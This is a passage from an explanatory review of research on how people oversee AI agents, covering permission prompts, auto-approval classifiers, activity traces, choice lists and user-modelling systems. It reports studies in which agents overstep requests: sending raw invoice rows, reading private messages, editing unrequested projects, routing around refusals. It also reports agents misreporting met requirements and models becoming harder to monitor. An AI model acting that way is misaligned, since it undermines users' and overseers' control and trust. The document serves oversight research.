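Auto mode mainly checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Many misaligned outputs involve no such action. Even a classifier that examined purchases probably wouldn't have stopped the teacher's agent, because the teacher had told it to buy the tickets.

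### What a prompt would need to show

People approve bad actions partly because the prompt gives them little information. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. More informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison of a file, usually accompany file edits rather than individual commands.

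The text of a command may not show its effects. A prompt to run a script, for instance, may look routine without showing what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The reports leave out the many occasions when nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often either problem leads to harm.

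*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested more informative prompts on a problem that no single action reveals. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the individual invoice rows into a report, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user has to know how the agent made the file to see the problem.

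Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four prompts. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the next added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The last organized the log's information around the consequence, with a sentence explaining that the agent had built an attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to an auditor.

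| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same information, organized by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The richer prompts helped people distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, and didn't just make them more cautious. The gap between the approval rates for safe and unsafe requests widened from about 37 percentage points with the short description to 62 with the consequence prompt. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organizing that information reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 further points, but this benefit is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended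 on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the two richest prompts.

People using the short description still refused 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Hossain's participants only had to review requests, and half of those were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt while busy with something else, which is closer to ordinary use. A prompt that takes twice as long to read might therefore help less in practice, because people would have more reason to stop reading it.

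The consequence prompts were also always accurate in the experiment, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software that would have to produce them, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations.

Seeing the original instructions again wouldn't have helped the teacher, because they didn't mention residency. Seeing the exact details, such as "Buy 50 child tickets at the state resident rate", might have helped, because they include the word "resident".

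### Setting the rules in advance

People could avoid repeated prompts by deciding once what an agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge.

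Participants in one group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own rules |
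|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions one at a time. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. In the group with a reviewing model, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participant, so a person approved every one that went ahead.

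People may have wanted some of the actions they approved. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach because it wasn't in the assigned task, yet at least 84% of each group approved it. Of the 23 rule-writers who saw a prompt about reading private messages, 17 agreed to it, which is harder to explain. They may have felt that setting a rule had already dealt with the matter, much as people in Zheng's experiment checked less closely after answering questions, but Yan's study didn't test this.

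The groups were not entirely random either, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rule-writing group alone. People who chose "never" for an action didn't see prompts for it, so those who answered the prompts were a more permissive set of people. All three groups reported similarly high levels of control.

### Watching the work

An activity trace includes much more information than a permission prompt, but people have to find the relevant part. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people three tasks to run at the same time in Magentic-UI, including the Seattle Aquarium task described earlier. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

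Only two people noticed the agent's assumption that they weren't state residents. A prompt from the agent alerted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them. The interface therefore has to let users correct errors as well as notice them.

Participants in that study wanted to leave agents running while they did other things, but returning to a long trace was hard. One said that after missing a point it was "hard for me to go back". Several also found the text and screenshots repetitive.

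Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried to make finished traces easier to check. In a study with 12 people, they compared a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short account with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked account and 65% with the list. They used each design on different tasks, so these figures are only a rough guide. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable, as with the flawed plans in He and colleagues' experiment.

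The last study tested a design that combined the list with the full trace and highlighted the evidence for each item. Twelve new participants used this design for four tasks and an ordinary trace for another four. They judged 77% of answers correctly with the new design and 73% with the ordinary trace, too small a difference to mean much with so few people. When they found an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new design and 271 with the ordinary trace. When they missed one, they were more confident in their wrong judgement with the new design (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary trace (3.6).

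Check marks beside the requirements may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the marks by hand based on the agent's account of its work, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark.

### When nothing looks wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct for two tasks. For another two, it failed an automatic check, with a comment explaining the problem. For the last two, it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that passing the check didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

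People fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time may have gone into repairing the code.

A visible failure didn't make people generally more vigilant. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so the size of the drop is unreliable. But the pattern fits what people said in earlier interviews, where one described a mistake that "snapped me out of it".

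Activity was a poor sign of careful checking, since people who fixed a defect spent a larger share of the task not typing than those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many hidden defects people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%.

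In a survey reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's written reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Agents may also show less reasoning in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A trace can still show that an agent selected a resident ticket, but it may not explain why.

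### Dashboards and checkpoints

Researchers have built dashboards that let people inspect and redirect agents, but few have tested whether these help people notice that something is wrong. AGDebugger, for example, displays the messages between several cooperating agents and lets a developer edit earlier ones. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), participants worked on runs they knew had failed. The study therefore tested how people find the cause of a known failure, but not whether they would notice a failure they didn't know about, as the teacher needed to.

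In a study with 14 people, *HANSEL* compared two ways of checking web agents' answers. Both included a step-by-step record of the agent's actions, so the comparison can't show whether that record helps.

A product can also pause at *checkpoints* during a task so the user can confirm the work so far. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared this with confirming only at the end, which it describes as the most common approach in current systems. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, the 48 participants preferred checkpoints because an early error can spoil later work and force a restart. A count of the errors people caught would be stronger evidence than their preference.

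The stage at which a product involves people may matter more than how well they perform at that stage. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an experiment on computer-use agents in which the oversight strategy had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well users corrected them.

The evidence is thinnest for status lists, because none of these experiments tested whether a list of several agents helps someone choose the right one to inspect. One developer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that when an agent delegates work to others, "you can't really perceive" what those agents are doing.

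### How developers oversee agents at work

Few developers watch continuously. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents for professional work, 12 of them at the same company as the researchers. They identified four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task.
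- *Co-planning* means agreeing on an approach with the agent, and often dividing the job into small pieces.
- *Real-time monitoring* means following the work and stepping in when necessary.
- *Post hoc review* means checking and correcting the result.

Developers talked most about reviewing the result. They rarely monitored agents in real time, and when they did, they mostly glanced at the trace. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had divided the work into small tasks that ran quickly and were easy to check afterward. Some developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often didn't work, so they stopped it, rewrote the request and started again.

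Developers also had trouble reviewing the result. They found code harder to understand when they hadn't written it, and each correction could change other parts of the program, so they had to review the program again. To save effort, many treated a sensible plan as evidence that the agent had followed it.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered detailed questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they checked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%), or when a request was unexpected (63.6%). These figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's experiment suggests that people may check less than they think.

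Refusing a request doesn't always convey what the user wants either, because most prompts have one button for both "don't do it like that" and "don't do it at all". After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had in mind.

Other interviewees described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than expected, such as changing several projects when the user had asked about one. Permissions limit what an agent can do, but the user still has to specify what they want within those limits.

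### Stepping in only when it matters

People who use an agent a lot seem to approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic reported this in a February 2026 study of Claude Code. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the main findings, and jc-aiwiki's *measuring agent autonomy anthropic* gives the figures. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the product at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate rose from 5% among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

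This could mean that experienced users know when to pay attention. Or they may need to interrupt more because they no longer see prompts, which would let them stop a bad action by refusing it. Anthropic noted another explanation in a passage reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew the product. The study counted interruptions but not the errors that should have led to one.

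Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem will get worse with use. Overseeing an agent takes attention, knowledge of the task and awareness of what the agent is doing. People who hand over the work get less practice at it, and long runs without trouble make it hard to stay alert. As a result, they are least prepared to step in when the agent most needs correcting, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an *irony of automation* in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train models on users' approvals, tired users may teach the models to produce work that is easy to approve.

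Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent acts and the user is expected to authorize each step. The drop in blocking during long sessions supports their point about fatigue. Their larger claim, that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them, depends mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use. The finding that better programmers caught more hidden defects shows that such skills matter, but not that agents erode them.

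The natural reply to their argument is that people oversee agents better when they review fewer, well-chosen actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 actions is dangerous. Someone who approves each action sees 999 safe requests for every dangerous one. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of safe actions and 83% of those that went too far. If it sent only the blocked actions to the user, the user would see about five prompts per 1,000 actions, and roughly one in six would be dangerous. Auto mode usually has Claude look for another approach instead of asking the user, and returns to manual approval only after repeated blocks.

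Mitchell and colleagues agree with part of this reply. They recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and grouping related actions for people to review together. But Yan's experiment suggests that people need a reason to refuse as well as fewer prompts. When a model reviewed the actions first, it referred ten to people, who hadn't requested seven of them but still approved 46% of those.

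Selective oversight also depends on something drawing the user's attention to the right action. A classifier can flag a deletion, and a failed test can reveal broken code. Neither would have alerted the teacher that a ticket price was wrong for this group when it was real and within budget.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organizations measure whether their staff catch such errors by occasionally planting harmless ones in an agent's work. Staff who miss them could then take a break or change tasks. The researchers warn that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, because an employer could use the same records to judge people's performance.

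## Does showing the choices an agent made unasked help people correct it?

An interface can draw attention to a doubtful choice without asking about it beforehand or displaying every step. The agent finishes its lookup, and the interface then lists the details the request left open, how the agent settled each one, and what a different choice would change. With invented prices, the list for the aquarium tickets might look like this:

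| Open detail | The agent's choice | Alternative | Effect on the $720 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residency | All 56 visitors live in the state | Some live elsewhere | +$3 per child, +$5 per adult |
| Ticket type | Timed entry | Flexible entry | +$112 |
| Price list | General admission | School-group rate | Unknown (the page didn't load) |

The teacher can spot the mistake from the first row alone, without having to think of residency unprompted or search a long record for the relevant step. If eight of the children live in another state, the total rises by $24.

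Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who devised the aquarium case, point out that when an interface shows only the agent's assumptions, users still have to work out what the alternatives were. They call a display that includes the alternatives an *Agentic Path Map*.

Such a list depends on software recognizing that the agent made a choice. In this case, the agent's own record shows that the request didn't mention residency, the page offered two rates, and the agent copied one. If the page had shown only the resident rate, the software would probably have had nothing to list.

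### Listing choices while the agent works

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched an agent work so they could catch errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped a run after noticing the agent looking in the wrong folder. But most found the activity trace too dense to follow. One person who couldn't evaluate what the agent was doing said, "I basically trust it." People who did spot a decision in the trace still found it hard to think of alternatives.

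The researchers then built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat. It collects the conversation, the agent's visible reasoning and any code the agent is writing, including code the screen doesn't show. For video, it takes sample frames. Once Sidecar has enough evidence, a fast language model picks out choices the agent made that the prompt didn't specify.

Each choice appears on a *decision card*, with the code or reasoning that supports it. If someone asks for an app to organize a potluck dinner, for example, a card might show that the agent has chosen a formula for how many dishes the guests should bring. *Explore cards* suggest things the agent hasn't done, such as tracking allergies. Users can ask Sidecar questions and draft their next message to the agent there, but Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

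Sixteen people each did one task with Sidecar and one without it, spending about 15 minutes on each. Half made short promotional videos, and the others built a potluck organizer and a browser game. The researchers deliberately left the task descriptions vague. Participants typically waited a little over a minute at a time for the agent.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
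| "I considered alternatives I would not have thought of on my own" (median, 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median, 1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" (median, 1 to 7) | 5.0 | 6.0 |

The differences in alternatives considered and mental demand were statistically significant, but the difference in noticing the AI's choices was not (p = 0.242). The question about noticing comes closest to measuring whether decision cards work as intended, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a real improvement. The question is also hard to answer accurately, because people can't count the choices they failed to notice.

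The interviews after the tasks were more encouraging. Several participants said the cards had revealed gaps in their prompts. One programmer described finding "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about", and someone making a video started thinking about what the prompt had left out and how the system might interpret it. Six people said they had noticed a decision they didn't want while the agent was still working. One of them saw what kind of game the agent was building, realized they wanted something else, and intervened. On the task without Sidecar, the same person didn't understand what the agent was doing until they saw the interface it had built.

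Some open details didn't need a card. A designer who didn't write code saw several real gaps in an algorithm but considered them irrelevant, because she had meant to leave such matters to the agent. She wanted to know where it had got the spacing and the font. In Ram and colleagues' terms, the algorithm was underconstrained for her and the font wasn't, though a programmer might have felt the opposite. A useful list therefore has to suit the reader as well as the task.

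The cards also took effort to read. Participants found them most helpful when they were about what the agent was doing at that moment, and tiring when they were about questions several steps ahead. One person described a loop in which each suggestion led to another before they had dealt with the last. Many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code, which could be a problem if the cards omit something important. Pu and colleagues didn't plant errors or measure how many important choices the cards missed. They tested the chat and both kinds of card together, so there is no way to tell from the results how much the decision cards contributed.

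### One analysis or several

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. The test used two questions for which reasonable analyses of the same data gave results ranging from negative to positive: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight.

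For each of two questions, participants estimated the answer and how uncertain they were, saw analysis that the researchers described as AI-generated, and then estimated the answer again. They saw one analysis for one question and several for the other. The single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine available, so relying on it heavily would mislead participants about the whole set.

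The researchers measured reliance with the Weight of Advice, which is how far people moved from their initial estimate toward the displayed value, as a share of the full distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's initial estimate is 0. They see one analysis with a result of 2.0 and change their estimate to 1.6, so the weight is 1.6/2.0 = 0.80. If they had instead seen three results, −1.0, 0.2 and 2.0, they might have moved only to 1.04. Measured against 2.0, the extreme they moved toward, the weight would be 1.04/2.0 = 0.52. This drop of 0.28 is the same as the average drop in the experiment.

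Of the people who saw several analyses, half saw all nine and half saw three (the lowest, the middle and the highest). The table shows the estimated differences, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| Measure | Several analyses compared with one | Nine compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) | −0.08 (−0.25 to 0.10) |
| Review time | +138 s (103 to 173) | +26 s (−64 to 115) |
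| Load from the task's complexity (1 to 9) | +0.67 (0.24 to 1.09) | +0.35 (−0.56 to 1.24) |
| Load from the presentation (1 to 9) | +0.41 (0.01 to 0.80) | +0.11 (−0.77 to 0.97) |
| Productive mental effort (1 to 9) | +0.18 (−0.15 to 0.51) | −0.17 (−0.84 to 0.49) |

People clearly relied less on the extreme result when they saw alternatives, but they also spent more than two extra minutes reading and needed somewhat more mental effort. Showing nine analyses may have reduced reliance slightly more than showing three, but every range in the last column includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish a difference. Three is a sensible starting point because it probably gives most of the benefit with less to read. It doesn't necessarily save computing time, because the system has to run enough analyses to identify the lowest, middle and highest results.

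When people saw several of the nine results, their final estimates also moved away from the extreme answer and ended closer to the middle of the nine. But the range of answers they considered plausible hardly widened, even though the analyses disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative.

When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative, such as a different statistical model. Ten wanted to change the model or the variables but didn't say how. One said that suitable methods were hard to think of "off the top of my head". This supports showing users specific alternatives instead of asking whether they would have done anything differently.

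The size of the benefit is specific to this study's design. An agent that chose a middling analysis would mislead people less than one that chose an extreme one, so showing alternatives would make less difference. The researchers also removed some very high and low weights, which they hadn't planned to do. Experts had written the analyses in advance, but in a real product an agent would need to produce a reasonable set.

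The aquarium price was wrong because of private information, the children's addresses. Participants in the experiment had no such information to make one of the analyses right for them. The study therefore shows that seeing alternatives makes people less attached to one arbitrary answer, but not that it helps them find the answer that fits their needs.

### How far apart can reasonable answers be?

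A list of alternatives is most useful when the agent's choices could change the conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyze international survey data on whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They gave some agents a pro-immigration belief, some an anti-immigration belief, and some neither. The agents tried more than 6,000 analyses, of which 4,392 passed quality checks and an AI review for serious errors in method. Of those, 71% found a negative effect and most of the rest found a positive one.

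The central 95% of the results spanned 0.040, while a typical analysis reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.014 wide. The choice of analysis therefore added about 2.8 times as much uncertainty as a single report showed. A user who read that interval correctly could still be far too confident in the answer.

Checking the method wouldn't reveal this either. Across four research questions, 86% of the agents' 160 final reports passed the AI review. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three accepted the report in 78% of cases. The reviewers often disagreed about individual reports, so their judgements were imprecise. But most of the reports looked sound individually, including many that reached opposite conclusions.

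Miao and colleagues gave agents opposing beliefs to explore a wide range of analyses, so an ordinary agent run several times would probably vary less. They also chose questions on which human researchers already disagreed. The figures therefore show how much reasonable answers can differ rather than how much they usually do.

A few decisions were especially influential. Analyses that counted the immigrants already living in a country tended to find a negative effect, while those that counted new arrivals tended to find a positive one. A good list would put that choice near the top and omit choices that barely affect the result. In the aquarium task, the software could change each assumption in turn and recalculate the total. It would then keep residency on the list and drop whether the tickets arrive in one file or 56.

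The researchers also propose a number that could accompany an answer. Their *m-value* measures how unusual a result is among the reasonable analyses of the same data. For a result *t*, it is

*m* = 2 × min(share of results ≤ *t*, share of results ≥ *t*).

If only 2% of analyses give a result as low as the agent's, *m* is 0.04, which suggests that the agent's choices led to an unusual answer. A result in the middle has an *m* near 1. The number depends on which analyses the software counts as reasonable, and it doesn't show which choice was responsible, so a user would still need the list to know what to change.

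Alternatives are also getting cheap to produce. A run of about 100 analyses cost $1.68, and mapping the whole immigration question cost about $100. However, an agent can't safely try every alternative. It can easily calculate both ticket prices, but it shouldn't buy two sets of tickets to see which one suits the teacher.

### Choices in long research runs

An agent that works for hours may make too many choices to fit in a short list. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers for *Atlas*, and all of them had trouble reconstructing what their agents had decided and why. One described silent "forks in the road" where the agent had picked one of five possible directions as a matter of taste. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. People delegated more when they could see that an agent's decisions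 were relevant to their question.

Atlas displays an agent's run as a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and the reasons it recorded. Users can open a step to see what it produced, or start from a finding and trace it back to the decision behind it.

Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own field. An agent spent an average of 84 minutes investigating each question. In a typical run, it postponed about 22 options and ruled out six. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary chat window with a document viewer, spending 20 minutes on each.

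Participants rated Atlas higher for making decisions clear, with a median of 6.0 out of 7 compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. The chat log included the same pursued, postponed and rejected options, but participants often failed to find them there. Eight people treated the rejected and postponed options as ideas they could return to. Median workload was also lower with Atlas, at 8.8 out of 20 compared with 12.0.

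Sidecar and the path maps increased mental effort, probably because Sidecar gave people something to read while they would otherwise have been waiting, and the path maps gave them more results to compare. Atlas reduced mental effort, probably because its users had to review a long run either way and the tree saved them some searching. A list of choices is therefore easier to justify when it replaces part of a review the user already has to do.

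Suh and colleagues measured what participants thought of the tool but didn't test whether they judged the research more accurately. During a week of optional use by six of the participants, there was one concrete case of a correction. A researcher had thought from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Two of the six also looked for the criteria behind the agent's decisions and couldn't find them. Knowing that an agent rejected an option is less useful if the user can't tell whether the agent had a good reason.

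### Asking first or showing afterwards

None of these studies directly compares asking about open details first with showing the agent's choices afterwards. Zheng and colleagues tested asking questions before an answer but had no group that saw a list of choices instead. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues argue that interrupting users about every decision is impractical, but nobody in their experiment answered questions first. The two experiments' results are not directly comparable, because one counted broken constraints that people accepted and the other measured how far people moved toward an extreme estimate.

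The closest evidence on whether a list helps people catch errors comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of Magentic-UI. A list of requirements and assumptions did best at exposing wrong answers, but a later version left people more confident about the errors they missed. The paper also reports that checking is harder when people's ideas of what counts as correct keep changing. Such people may find it easier to react to a finished result than to answer questions about it in advance.

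Asking first prevents wasted work, but the user has to answer without seeing the consequences. Once the agent had read the aquarium's price list, it could have shown the user how much each non-resident would add to the cost.

Showing choices afterwards lets the agent finish without waiting, which suits work that is easy to redo, as the rule for when to ask implies. But the user sees the agent's choice before considering the alternatives, and may treat it as the default. When the agent presented options with reasons, one Atlas interviewee followed its top recommendation about 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, but we can't tell from this figure whether the interviewee would have chosen the same options independently.

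In research, choosing after seeing the results also carries a risk. A few participants in the path-map experiment worried about *p-hacking*, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result, and one participant chose the analysis that best reflected their existing beliefs. A researcher can avoid this by deciding how to measure immigration before seeing any results. A teacher choosing between timed and flexible tickets doesn't face this risk, and seeing the prices first is useful.

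*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents that turn a written brief into settings for software that designs the shape of a part. Letting the main model ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but the model also asked 45 questions about tasks whose briefs were already complete. When the researchers limited it to asking about details it had marked as assumed, the unnecessary questions stopped, but it lost three correct outcomes because it didn't ask about some of the assumptions it had marked.

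An interface could display those marked assumptions without relying on the agent to ask. This display might have exposed the three errors. But the study had no human participants, so it can't show whether an engineer would have read the list and noticed them.

A product can also combine the two approaches. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes image-generating agents, built by Hahn and colleagues, that ask questions before drawing and also keep an editable graph of what they believe the user wants. A user could answer a question about the main subject and then correct a belief the agent never asked about. The researchers tested these agents with simulated users who already knew what the image should look like, so the results don't settle how real people would divide their attention between the questions and the graph.

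A direct comparison would randomly assign people to answer the agent's questions first, see a list of its choices afterwards, do both or do neither. Each person's brief would include a fact they hadn't told the agent, such as where the children live, that conflicts with the agent's default. The researchers could then measure how many final results fit the brief, how many correct choices people changed, and how much time they spent, including any rework.

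Some results should also contain an error that neither the questions nor the list mentions. People in Zheng's experiment missed more errors in the parts of an answer they had been asked about, and a list might similarly lead people to miss errors in anything it appears to cover. A list of choices also wouldn't reveal an ordinary mistake, such as a faulty calculation. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who missed hidden defects had often run tests and inspected the output, but these checks hadn't produced the evidence that would have exposed the defects.

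For the aquarium tickets, the permission prompt is a good place to show the residency row, because by then the agent has seen both prices and the teacher can still change the order.

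## If models get better at guessing what people want, will the interface still matter?

The agent wouldn't need to show the teacher a residency row if it already had the children's addresses. Models increasingly use past conversations, stored notes and the user's behavior as well as the request, so people may be able to say less and still get what they want. If so, forms, questions and lists of choices may only make up for a temporary weakness in models.

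### How software builds a model of its user

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that learns about a person from what appears on their computer. A language model takes in screenshots, notifications and emails and writes *propositions*, which are plain statements about the user, each with a confidence score. For example, a wedding invitation might lead to the propositions that a friend has invited the user (confidence 1.0) and that the user needs to buy or rent a suit (0.4). Each proposition also has a score for how quickly it will go out of date and a link to the observations behind it. When something new appears, the system finds related propositions and revises them.

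An agent could use these propositions to fill in details without asking. It could also use the confidence scores as the *p* in the rule for when to ask a question, provided the scores are accurate.

In the first test, 18 people fed their last 200 emails into the system. They judged 76% of its propositions correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The researchers checked the confidence scores with the *Brier score*, which is the average of

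(*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. The system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't search its earlier propositions. But giving every proposition a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so an agent that took the system's scores at face value would have gained little from them.

In the second test, the system watched five people's screens for five days. The participants judged 79% of its propositions correct, but its Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every proposition 50% confidence. In both tests, most of the error came from too little confidence in true propositions. An agent using these confidence scores would tend to ask unnecessary questions, which is safer than being overconfident.

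The five participants also used Gumbo, an assistant that makes suggestions based on the propositions. They rated a quarter of its suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. Without being asked, it worked out the budget and destination for one person who was moving across the country, then planned a schedule backward from the move-in date. Another 21% of suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. The participants were all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, so they may have been more inclined than most people to like it.

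*Just-In-Time Objectives* (Lam, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes less intrusive software that guesses the user's immediate goal from a single screenshot, such as "Enhance TA role description" for someone editing a handbook for teaching assistants. It then generates several responses aimed at that goal and picks the one that serves it best. In an online study, 205 people each submitted two screenshots of their own work and rated 77% of the guessed goals accurate or very accurate. About two-thirds of the time, they preferred the resulting feedback and tool designs to those the same model produced without a stated goal.

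Participants also chose their most important goal from three guesses by the software or wrote their own. They picked a guess 97.8% of the time, but Lam and colleagues warn that this doesn't measure accuracy, because clicking takes less effort than writing. Participants chose the software's top guess in only 42.9% of cases. If the software had acted on that guess without showing the other two, it would have pursued a less important goal more than half the time.

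### Memory features and newer models

Chatbots already save information about their users. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved from the conversations of users who donated their data. Users had explicitly requested only 4% of these memories, with phrases such as "remember" or "note that". A larger analysis, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), found almost the same share among 7,051 memory updates. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the memories they examined were directly based on what the user had said.

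These studies show that people can supply background information without deciding to, but not whether the notes improved the answers or led people to leave more out of their requests.

*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can infer unstated preferences. Forty-two people logged their daily lives for 28 to 44 days and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Researchers asked 54 models to predict the answers. With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8%. With the full log they averaged 47.2%, and a written profile of the person added another 3.5 points.

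The best result from the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6-Astra reached 73.2% when it also had the profile and a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, which a real assistant would not have. Newer models usually did better, but not always. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.5%, Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% and Opus 5.5 scored 69.5%.

These figures probably overstate how well the models guess, because software generated about half the logged events to fill gaps, partly from the survey answers. Removing those events lowered the accuracy of predictions from the log by 2 to 11 points in the four models tested that way. More data doesn't necessarily help much, since *APeB* (2026), a test of AI shopping agents, found that giving models a longer purchase history had limited benefit.

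### Which details can a model fill in?

Better guessing should help most with details where the user would accept any reasonable choice, and the interface will probably matter less for these. The models that Yang and colleagues tested already met many unstated requirements, and an agent that remembers earlier trips could deliver the tickets in the format the teacher used last time.

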